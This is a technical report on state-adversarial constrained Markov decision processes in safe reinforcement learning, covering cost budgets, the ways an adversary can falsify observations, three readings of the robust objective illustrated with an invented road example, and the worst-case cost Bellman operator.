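# State-adversarial constrained Markov decision processes

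## Cost budgets and false observations: the background

A state-adversarial constrained Markov decision process (SA-CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must make a sequence of decisions while keeping an accumulating cost, such as time spent too close to an obstacle, within a budget. The agent cannot trust its observations, because an adversary may replace each of them with a false one from a limited set. The model belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward how to act, and specifically to safe reinforcement learning, where agents must respect safety limits even when breaking them would earn more reward. It combines the budget from an older model, the constrained Markov decision process, with the false observations from another, the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

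### Decisions, rewards and discounting

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A distribution $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state.

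The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy of this form is memoryless, since it uses only the current observation. Other policies may use the whole history. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_r^{\pi}(\mu_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

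The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ in general. Multiplying a value by $1-\gamma$ converts it to an average per step.

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state at once. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) restates this result and shows that it no longer holds when a constraint is added.

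### Adding a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second function $c(s,a)$, the cost, beside the reward. The cost has its own value $V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0)$, with $c$ in place of $r$ in the formula above, and the agent has a budget $\kappa$. The task is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\mu_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0) \le \kappa .$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. The budget limits expected cost, so a feasible policy can still exceed it on a particular run. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) describes a standard example from telecommunications, where transmitting at full power keeps delay low and the operator wants the lowest delay that a limit on power permits.

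One could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP, but the weight is hard to choose. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out that there is no straightforward relation between the weight and the cost of the resulting policy, so a designer who knows the permitted cost would have to search for the weight that produces it.

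### The occupancy measure and the linear program

Taken as a function of the policy, the value is awkward to optimise. Action probabilities at early steps multiply those at later steps, and the problem is not convex. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\, a_t=a),$$

the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The shares add up to 1. Reward and cost are both linear in them: $(1-\gamma)V_r^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and likewise for $c$.

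Not every table of shares is possible, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For each state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

These balance equations, together with $\rho \ge 0$, describe the possible occupancy measures exactly. Any solution $\rho$ is the occupancy measure of the memoryless policy $\pi(a|s) = \rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. (The agent never reaches states where the denominator is zero, so the policy can choose any action there.) Memory therefore doesn't help in a CMDP. For any policy that uses memory, applying this formula to its occupancy measure gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and hence the same reward and cost.

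The CMDP has thereby become a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. It has one unknown per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality for the budget:

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the balance equations and} \quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le (1-\gamma)\kappa .$$

Standard solvers handle such programs efficiently when the sets of states and actions are finite and not too large.

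### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function always reaches its maximum over a polytope at some corner, so an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimum. The budget cuts the polytope with a plane, creating new corners that can lie partway along an edge between two deterministic policies.

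*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with a two-state example. In the left state the agent can stay, for reward 0 and cost 1, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 2. In the right state it can only stay, for reward 1 and cost 0. These costs are the post's second reward function with its sign reversed and a constant added. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The process starts on the left with probability 0.8, and the budget is 1.

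Always staying on the left earns 0.2 in expectation and costs 0.8. Always moving right earns 1 but costs 1.6, which is over the budget of 1. An agent that moves right with probability 1/4 has an expected cost of exactly 1 and earns 0.4, twice the reward of the only feasible deterministic policy. That probability depends on the starting distribution. If the agent started in the left state only half the time, always moving right would cost 1 and would be feasible. So, in general, no single policy for a CMDP is best for every starting distribution.

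An optimal policy needs little randomness. By a theorem of Eitan Altman's that Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate, a finite CMDP with $K$ constraints has an optimal memoryless policy with at most $K$ randomisations, counted as the actions it uses beyond one per state. With a single budget, the agent randomises in at most one state, but it may return to that state many times and randomise on each visit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes optimal policies that avoid this repeated randomisation by varying their actions over time, so that the number of constraints limits the randomisation along any one trajectory. Forbidding randomness altogether can sharply reduce the reward, and it makes finding out whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

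An agent can also randomise by drawing one of several deterministic policies at the start of an episode and following it throughout. The occupancy measure of this start-of-episode mixture is the weighted average of the individual policies' occupancy measures, so in a CMDP such mixtures achieve exactly the same rewards and costs as memoryless randomised policies. But converting such a mixture into a memoryless policy means setting action probabilities for each state, and an agent can only follow them if it knows which state it is in.

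### Strong duality

Many learning algorithms avoid the linear program, which becomes unwieldy in large problems, and use a Lagrange multiplier instead. They put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on cost and study

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi}(\mu_0) - \lambda\big(V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0) - \kappa\big), \qquad d(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, maximizing $L$ over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. A feasible policy has $V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa$, so the bracket in $L$ is zero or negative and $L$ is at least the policy's reward. The maximum $d(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the optimum of the CMDP for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this bound. In a general non-convex problem, the smallest bound can still exceed the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap.

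In a CMDP the duality gap is zero, which is called strong duality. Paternain and colleagues prove this for bounded rewards under Slater's condition, which requires some policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. They show that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets, some policy has that average as its occupancy measure, and it earns the average of the two rewards at a cost no higher than the average of the two budgets. Because the function is concave, it has a tangent line at $\kappa$ that never falls below it, and the slope of that line is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. For finite models, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves strong duality directly from linear programming duality.

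In the two-state example, the optimal multiplier is $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda < 1$, always moving right maximises $L$, so $d(\lambda) = 1 - 0.6\lambda$. When $\lambda > 1$, staying left maximises $L$, so $d(\lambda) = 0.2 + 0.2\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 1$, where $d(1) = 0.4$ equals the reward of the best feasible policy.

So the Lagrangian method gives the correct optimal value, but recovering an optimal policy takes more care. With a multiplier of 1, every policy in the example has $L = 0.4$, including the one that always moves right and exceeds the budget by 60%. An algorithm that found the correct multiplier and then solved the resulting MDP could return that policy. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also reports that strong duality can fail once an adversary influences the dynamics, since the adversary's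 worst action for the reward need not be its worst for the constraint.

### When the observation is false

All of this assumes that the agent sees the true state, but real agents rely on sensor readings, which can be wrong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. Suppose the receiver places the car one metre to the left of its true position, and a wall runs along the right-hand side. A policy that aims for the middle of the lane will steer right, towards the wall. The road and the car's mechanics have not changed, and the policy may be flawless when the coordinates are correct.

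To study the worst such error, Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds an adversary $\nu$, a function from states to states, and a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state, which contains the observations the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. At each step, the adversary shows the agent $\nu(s)$, a member of $B(s)$, and the agent draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. The environment then moves from the true state according to $p(\cdot|s,a)$. The resulting behaviour is the attacked policy, $\pi\circ\nu$. For fixed $\pi$ and $\nu$, it is another policy in the original MDP, so the usual value formulas apply.

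The sets $B(s)$ limit what the adversary can show, since an adversary free to show anything could make observations worthless. They typically contain states close to $s$, within the sensor's error. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary is deterministic, looks only at the current state and does not change over time. They argue that this fits many known attacks, which compute a perturbation from the current input and a trained network with fixed parameters. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), lets $\nu$ randomise, but against a fixed policy some deterministic adversary always does at least as well as any randomised one.

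In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal under true observations receives no reward when the adversary shows it the wrong states. A policy that acts at random is unaffected because it ignores its observations. They also show that an SA-MDP need not have a memoryless policy that is best from every state.

Partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) and robust MDPs are similar models. In a POMDP, the agent also cannot see the true state, but its observations come from a fixed probability distribution, whereas the worst $\nu$ depends on the policy under attack. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities are uncertain.

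The name "adversarial MDP" can also confuse readers, because it usually refers to a different model. In that model, which *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) traces to Even-Dar and co-authors in 2009, the losses can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next while the transition probabilities stay the same. The learner is judged by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) adds cost constraints to this problem, which brings the vocabulary very close to that of the SA-CMDP, but its learner observes every state correctly. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) still uses the name in this sense.

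### How much a false observation changes behaviour

A false observation does harm only through the actions it leads to, so the theory needs a measure of how far two action distributions differ. The usual choice is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1 when it observes its true position, and a shifted reading changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3) = 0.3$, which is the smallest possible probability that the actions under the two readings differ, over all ways of pairing their random draws. One pairing that achieves this uses the same random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for both readings. The car brakes under the true reading if $u < 0.9$ and under the shifted one if $u < 0.6$,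 so the actions differ only when $u$ falls between 0.6 and 0.9. A policy that acts identically on all of $B(s)$ has distance 0 there, and the adversary cannot influence it in that state. For a deterministic policy, the distance between two observations is either 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues use the largest such distance over the perturbation sets to bound the loss of reward under attack, and they train policies to keep it small.

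### Bringing in the cost

Zhang and colleagues' adversary tries to lower the reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, placed the same kind of adversary in a CMDP, with $B(s)$ a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the true state. An attacked policy then has a reward value, $V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}$, and a cost value, $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$. They argue that the cost value matters more, because losing some reward on the way to a goal is much less serious than a collision. A sharp fall in reward might also reveal the attack. They therefore judge an adversary first by how much it raises the cost, and then by whether the reward stays high. Ordinary CMDP solutions are vulnerable to such an adversary. Whenever the budget limits the reward, the optimal policy uses the whole budget, as the agent in the two-state example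 does, so any increase in cost puts it over the limit.

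## How the constrained problem with an adversary is stated

### The model

An SA-CMDP is a tuple

$$(S,\,A,\,B,\,p,\,r,\,c,\,\gamma,\,\mu_0,\,\kappa).$$

A state-adversarial constrained MDP takes its states, actions, perturbation sets, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor from the SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues. It takes its cost function, starting distribution and budget from the constrained problem of Liu and colleagues.

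Each step runs as in the SA-MDP, except that the true state and the action now determine a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ as well as a reward. With $f$ standing for either $r$ or $c$, the value of the attacked policy is

$$V_f^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad s_0\sim\mu_0,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|\nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot|s_t,a_t).$$

The worst-case cost of $\pi$ is the maximum of $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)$ over all permitted adversaries, and $\pi$ is robustly feasible if this maximum is at most $\kappa$. The maximum exists because a finite state space allows only finitely many functions $\nu$ with $\nu(s)\in B(s)$. Usually $B(s)$ contains $s$, so the adversary may leave the observation unchanged. The worst-case cost is then at least the ordinary cost, and every robustly feasible policy is also feasible in the ordinary sense. If $B(s)=\{s\}$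 for every $s$, the model is a plain CMDP.

The adversary takes no actions in the environment. In state $s$ it can only choose which observation from $B(s)$ the agent sees, and the agent then acts according to the distribution its policy assigns to that observation. An adversary that randomises can also produce mixtures of these distributions. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the attacked policy as $\sum_{\bar s} g(\bar s|s)\,\pi(a|\bar s)$, where $g(\bar s|s)$ is the probability of showing $\bar s$ in state $s$. So the agent's own policy determines how much the adversary can do, which is unusual for a game.

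Like a CMDP, the SA-CMDP averages both values over starting states drawn from $\mu_0$. Zhang and colleagues sought a policy that is best from every state, but such a policy may not exist, because raising the worst-case value from one state can lower it from another. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) avoids this trade-off in the multi-agent setting by maximising the worst-case value averaged over the starting states, as the SA-CMDP does.

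### The road example

The following example was made up for this report. At each step a road is either clear or blocked, with probability 1/2 each, independently of all earlier steps. The agent sees a label, "clear" or "blocked", and drives fast or slowly. Driving fast earns a reward of 1, and incurs a cost of 1 if the road is blocked. Driving slowly earns no reward and incurs no cost. The cost budget is 0.1 per step, which gives a discounted budget of $\kappa = 0.1/(1-\gamma)$, or 1 when $\gamma=0.9$.

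The agent's actions do not affect the road, so one step can be analysed alone. A memoryless policy consists of two numbers, the probability $x$ of driving fast on "clear" and the probability $y$ of driving fast on "blocked".

Suppose first that the labels are true. The expected reward per step is $(x+y)/2$ and the expected cost is $y/2$. Driving fast on a clear road adds reward at no cost, so the best policy sets $x=1$. The cost budget of 0.1 limits $y$ to 0.2, which gives an expected reward of 0.6. The best deterministic policy, fast on "clear" and slow on "blocked", has an expected reward of 0.5.

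Now suppose the adversary can show either label on either road. If it always shows "clear", the agent drives fast on blocked roads with probability $x$, at a cost of $x/2$, so robust feasibility requires $x\le 0.2$. If it always shows "blocked", robust feasibility similarly requires $y\le 0.2$. These two limits are also sufficient, because an agent that obeys them drives fast on a blocked road with probability at most 0.2 whichever label it sees. The unattacked optimum, which has $x=1$, is therefore not robustly feasible.

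A robustly feasible policy never drives fast with probability above 0.2, so it cannot earn more than 0.2. The policy $x=y=0.2$ ignores the sensor and earns exactly 0.2 against every adversary. If $x$ and $y$ can only be 0 or 1, the only robustly feasible policy is to always drive slowly, which earns 0. Randomising therefore raises the best reward under attack from 0 to 0.2, compared with a gain of 0.1 when the labels are true.

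### What "for all ν" leaves open

Liu and colleagues state the robust problem as

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\le\kappa,\quad\forall\nu .$$

The constraint requires the cost to stay within the budget $\kappa$ under every permitted adversary $\nu$. The reward also depends on $\nu$, but the formula does not specify which adversary to use there.

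Generally, no single policy solves the constrained problem for every adversary $\nu$. In the road example, the optimum is $x=1$, $y=0.2$ against an adversary that leaves the labels alone, but $x=0.2$, $y=1$ against one that always swaps them.

The training method in the same paper is more specific than the formula. It collects experience under one attacker at a time and computes both the reward and the cost from it. Its Lagrangian, $V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-\lambda(V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}-\kappa)$, has the same $\nu$ in both terms. This is a valid problem, but the formula could also describe two others.

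### Three readings of the objective

The most cautious reading measures reward and cost each under its own worst adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad\max_{\nu'}V_c^{\pi\circ\nu'}(\mu_0)\le\kappa .$$

The solution guarantees a reward of at least the stated amount and a cost of at most $\kappa$ against any single adversary. This does not mean that two adversaries attack at once. The formulation suits an operator who needs the task done even under attack, or who doesn't know what an attacker would be trying to achieve.

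Work on uncertain dynamics already uses this form. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, study a robust CMDP, which is a robust MDP with a cost budget. They take the lowest return and the highest cost that the uncertain dynamics allow, each under its own transition probabilities, and their algorithm estimates the two separately. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) has the same objective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) trains two adversarial networks, one to cause safety violations and one to lower performance.

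The second reading uses one common adversary for both quantities. For it to be well defined, someone has to say what this adversary wants. If it wants to maximise cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}V_r^{\pi\circ\nu_c}(\mu_0)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu_c}(\mu_0)\le\kappa,\qquad \nu_c\in\arg\max_{\nu}V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0),$$

where $\nu_c$ changes whenever $\pi$ does. The constraint is as strict as before: as Liu and colleagues remark, a policy that stays within the budget under the cost-maximising adversary does so under every other. Only the reward is measured differently. This reading suits someone who can name the attacker's aim, such as a company that expects sabotage meant to cause accidents.

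Liu and colleagues also train against an adversary that maximises reward, but this gives a weaker guarantee. If a policy meets the budget under this adversary, then under any attack it earns at most what the best feasible policy earns without an attack. They call a policy "tempting" if it earns more than that limit, and a tempting policy always breaks the budget. But a policy can also break the budget while earning little, so ruling out tempting policies does not ensure safety.

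A common adversary can also leave the reward undetermined. For example, the road policy $x=0.2$, $y=0$ is robustly feasible. To maximise its cost, the adversary must show "clear" on blocked roads. Clear roads incur no cost, so the adversary may show either label there, and the reward is 0.2 if it shows "clear" and 0.1 if it shows "blocked". The unattacked reward is 0.1, and an adversary minimising the reward would always show "blocked", which reduces it to 0.

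Nor can one recover the separate worst cases by giving a single adversary a weighted objective. For any policy and any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$,

$$\min_{\nu}\big[V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-\lambda V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\big]\;\ge\;\min_{\nu}V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-\lambda\max_{\nu}V_c^{\pi\circ\nu},$$

because the adversary on the left has to make one choice serve both purposes. For the policy just described and $\lambda=1$, the left side is 0 per step. The right side is $0-0.1=-0.1$. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* makes the same objection for adversaries that act on the dynamics.

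The third reading measures the reward without any attack and keeps the worst-case cost:

$$\max_{\pi}V_r^{\pi}(\mu_0)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad\max_{\nu}V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\le\kappa .$$

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, prefer to maximize return without attacks while enforcing the constraint under attack. They reason that attacks are rare, so efficiency matters mainly in normal operation, and that during an attack the main concern is that the vehicle does not crash. Mankowitz and colleagues offer the same combination as an alternative to their more cautious objective, and recommend it when disturbances are expected to affect the constraint much more than the return.

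When the adversary can show either label on the road, all three readings give an optimal reward of 0.2. They differ if the sensor can only give false alarms, so that a clear road may appear as "blocked" but a blocked road always appears as "blocked". The cost is then $y/2$ under every adversary, and $x$ is unrestricted. If reward is measured without attack, the best value is 0.6, achieved by the old optimum $x=1$, $y=0.2$. The best worst-case reward is still 0.2, since the adversary can raise the alarm at every step. With a common cost-maximising adversary, the old optimum's reward can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, because every adversary causes the same cost and so counts as cost-maximising.

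This variant also shows a weakness of the most cautious reading, under which the policies $x=y=0.2$ and $x=1$, $y=0.2$ are equally good because both have a worst-case reward of 0.2. Without an attack, the first policy earns only 0.2, while the second earns 0.6. A designer who adopts this reading should at least use the unattacked reward to break ties.

### What the adversary may change and what it sees

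*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each step into the moments when information passes between agent and environment. An attacker could interfere at any of them, by changing the state itself, the observation, the action after the agent has chosen it, or the reward the agent receives. In an SA-CMDP, the attacker can change only the observation.

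One experiment shows how much the agent's return depends on this choice. The agent has 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid to a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step, with a penalty of 20 for entering a lava cell. The attacker can act only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. The same policy earns −100 under the optimal attack on observations, −160 under the optimal attack on actions, and 0 under the optimal attack on states. With a policy computed to withstand these attacks, the agent walks between the two regions and still earns 3.

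The perturbation sets are also a modelling choice. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses a ball, as Liu and colleagues do, limiting the change in each coordinate to $\varepsilon$, and notes that most related research does the same. McMahan and colleagues allow more general sets $B(s,o)$, which depend on both the true state and the observation the agent would have received. For instance, a forged camera image might have to resemble the real one.

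In the SA-CMDP the adversary knows the policy and the true state but not the agent's random draw, which matters for any policy that randomises. Suppose the agent with $x=y=0.2$ makes a separate draw for each label in advance, and the adversary can see both. On a blocked road, the adversary shows a label that makes the agent drive fast, if either does. At least one does with probability $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.18 per step. If the agent used the same draw for both labels, the cost would stay at 0.1 because both labels would lead to the same action.

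Real attackers often lack full knowledge of the system. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker uses demonstrations to learn a score for constraint violations, a model of the dynamics and a substitute for the victim's policy. It then uses these to search for harmful perturbations. This is a realistic test of a controller, but passing it does not show that a policy is robustly feasible, because an attacker with full knowledge might cause a higher cost.

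### Who commits first

In all three readings the agent fixes its policy first and the adversary responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the agent as leader. McMahan and colleagues defend this order by arguing that preparing for one known attack is unsafe, because the attacker may switch methods or lie about its method to lure the agent into a policy that serves the attacker.

The opposite order, in which the adversary commits first, never hurts the agent and can help it. An agent that knew the labels were always swapped would reverse them and earn 0.6. But in the road example, the adversary could commit to always showing "clear". The label would then carry no information, and the agent would again earn 0.2. So the order doesn't affect the optimal reward in this example.

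Committing first is also computationally hard. McMahan and colleagues show that finding an approximately optimal policy against observation attacks is NP-hard, even without a cost constraint. This remains hard when the attack is fixed and known, because the agent then faces a partially observable problem. They also show how to compute an optimal defence in polynomial time in several settings where the environment is fully observable and the attacker cannot alter the observations.

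### Whether the adversary may change over time

The function $\nu$ gives the same false observation each time the environment is in the same state. Wu and colleagues instead allow an arbitrary sequence of perturbations $\delta_0,\delta_1,\dots$, each within the $\varepsilon$-ball. This extra freedom does not raise the worst-case discounted cost of a memoryless policy, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are observations, and an ordinary MDP has a solution that depends only on the current state. If the agent has memory, the adversary may need memory as well.

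Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, restrict the adversary differently, by coupling each perturbation to the previous one. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the change from $p_{t-1}$ to $p_t$ cannot exceed an allowance $\bar\epsilon_t$, which grows over time according to $\bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. This describes an attack that drifts and builds up without sudden jumps. They constrain the worst-case cost, but the equation they use to compute it allows the adversary to choose any point in the $\varepsilon$-ball at every step, regardless of the previous perturbation. The result therefore covers every coupled attack that stays inside the ball, but may overestimate the cost such an attack can cause.

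### Expected cost or no unsafe state at all

A budget on expected cost allows some violations. In the road example, the robust optimal policy drives fast on a blocked road once in ten steps on average. Wu and colleagues instead require that the agent never enter a set $U$ of unsafe states within a finite horizon, whatever the perturbations. For a given policy, their algorithm computes a guaranteed lower bound on the largest $\varepsilon$ at which this requirement holds.

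In an SA-CMDP with finitely many states, one can express a similar requirement by giving every unsafe state a cost of 1 and setting $\kappa=0$. An expected cost of zero means the agent has no chance of entering $U$. Randomising then no longer helps the agent use its budget, because even a small probability of a dangerous action exceeds it. With a budget of 0 on the road and an adversary that can show either label, the agent must always drive slowly.

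*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* measures undiscounted cost over an episode, which equals the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. An attack that ends the episode early, for example by making a robot fall over, can lower this total while doing more harm, so the evaluation also reports the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that end early. The discounted sum in the SA-CMDP has the same problem if a crash ends the episode and the cost function assigns no cost to the crash.

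## Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy

All three readings of the robust problem contain the same constraint, so all three require the worst-case cost of a policy, which is its maximum cost over all adversaries. If the policy is memoryless, finding the worst adversary is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP, even though there can be a great many adversaries. For example, with 100 states and five permitted observations in each, there are $5^{100}$ deterministic adversaries.

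### The adversary's own decision process

Fix a memoryless policy $\pi$. In state $s$, the adversary chooses an observation $\tilde s$ from $B(s)$, the agent draws an action from $\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)$, and the environment charges a cost and moves on. The adversary cannot influence the agent's draw once it has chosen $\tilde s$, so it can treat that draw as part of the environment's randomness. Averaging over the draw gives a cost and a transition probability that depend only on $s$ and $\tilde s$:

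$$\hat c(s,\tilde s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\tilde s)\,c(s,a),\qquad \hat p(s'|s,\tilde s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\tilde s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

Fixing the policy $\pi$ defines an MDP for the adversary with the original states, in which the actions available in state $s$ are the observations in $B(s)$. The adversary $\nu$ is a policy in this MDP, and its discounted cost is $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$. Liu and colleagues instead let the adversary choose any state as the observation but impose a large penalty for choosing one outside $B(s)$, so an optimal adversary never does.

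In the road example, the fixed policy is the unattacked optimum, which drives fast with probability $x=1$ when shown "clear" and $y=0.2$ when shown "blocked". The adversary's MDP has two states and two actions in each. On a blocked road, the agent's expected cost is 1 if the adversary shows "clear" and 0.2 if it shows "blocked". On a clear road, the cost is 0 for either label. The next road is clear or blocked with equal probability, whatever the adversary shows.

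The construction needs a memoryless policy. If the agent remembered earlier observations, its response to $\tilde s$ would depend on what the adversary had shown before, and the current state would no longer determine $\hat c$ and $\hat p$.

### The worst-case cost Bellman operator

Let $U(s)$ be a guess at the highest discounted cost an adversary can cause from state $s$. One can improve the guess by letting the adversary choose the current observation and using $U$ only for what comes afterwards:

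$$(\mathcal T U)(s)=\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\tilde s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,U(s')\Big].$$

This is the worst-case cost Bellman operator. A Bellman operator updates an estimate of value by looking one step ahead. Zhang and colleagues used the corresponding operator for reward, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

Applying $\mathcal T$ to two different guesses brings them closer together. Let $\|U-V\|$ be the largest difference between guesses $U$ and $V$ in any state. For a fixed observation $\tilde s$, the immediate costs cancel, and the two sums differ by $\gamma$ times an average of $U(s')-V(s')$, which is at most $\gamma\|U-V\|$. Maximising over observations cannot widen the difference. If $\tilde s$ is the best choice under $U$, then $(\mathcal T V)(s)$ is at least what $\tilde s$ gives under $V$, so $(\mathcal T U)(s)$ exceeds $(\mathcal T V)(s)$ by at most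 $\gamma\|U-V\|$. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ exchanged. Therefore

$$\|\mathcal T U-\mathcal T V\|\le\gamma\,\|U-V\|.$$

An operator with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a function $W$ with $\mathcal T W=W$, and applying it repeatedly converges to $W$ from any starting guess. Each application multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial value takes at most 44 applications when $\gamma=0.9$ and 919 when $\gamma=0.995$, the discount factor in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

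It remains to show that $W$ is the worst-case cost. Because $W=\mathcal T W$, the expected immediate cost in state $s$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $W$ in the next state is at most $W(s)$, whatever the adversary shows. Applying this inequality $n$ times shows that the expected discounted cost of the first $n$ steps, plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected value of $W$ in the state reached, is at most $W(s)$. The last term vanishes as $n$ grows. No adversary can therefore cause a cost above $W(s)$, even if it randomises, remembers the past or changes its method over time.

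Some adversary attains $W(s)$. Let $\nu^*(s)$ be an observation that attains the maximum in $(\mathcal T W)(s)$. Every inequality in the chain then becomes an equality, so $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)=W(s)$. The adversary $\nu^*$ is deterministic and stationary, meaning it always returns the same observation for a given state. It is the worst adversary from every starting state, so the worst-case cost of $\pi$ is $\sum_s\mu_0(s)W(s)$ for any starting distribution $\mu_0$.

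For the unattacked optimum on the road with $\gamma=0.9$, let $m$ be the average of $W$ over the two states. Then $W(\text{blocked})=1+0.9m$ and $W(\text{clear})=0.9m$. Averaging these gives $m=0.5+0.9m$, so $m=5$, or 0.5 per step. The discounted budget is 1.

Xu and colleagues give a version of the operator for deterministic policies that maximises over the set of actions the observations in $B(s)$ can induce, instead of over the observations themselves. To bound this set for a neural network, they use convex relaxation, which encloses the network's possible outputs in a simpler region. The region usually includes some actions that no permitted observation would produce, so the method tends to overestimate the worst-case cost. However, the training target printed in their paper takes a minimum over these actions where their operator takes a maximum. As written, it would train the network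 on the lowest cost an attacker could cause from the next step on. This may be a slip in the text, since the minimum would be correct for reward.

### Tempting policies and the two attacks

An attacker can aim directly at cost. Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost adversary does this, and its exact form is the $\nu^*$ just constructed:

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}\in\arg\max_\nu V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0).$$

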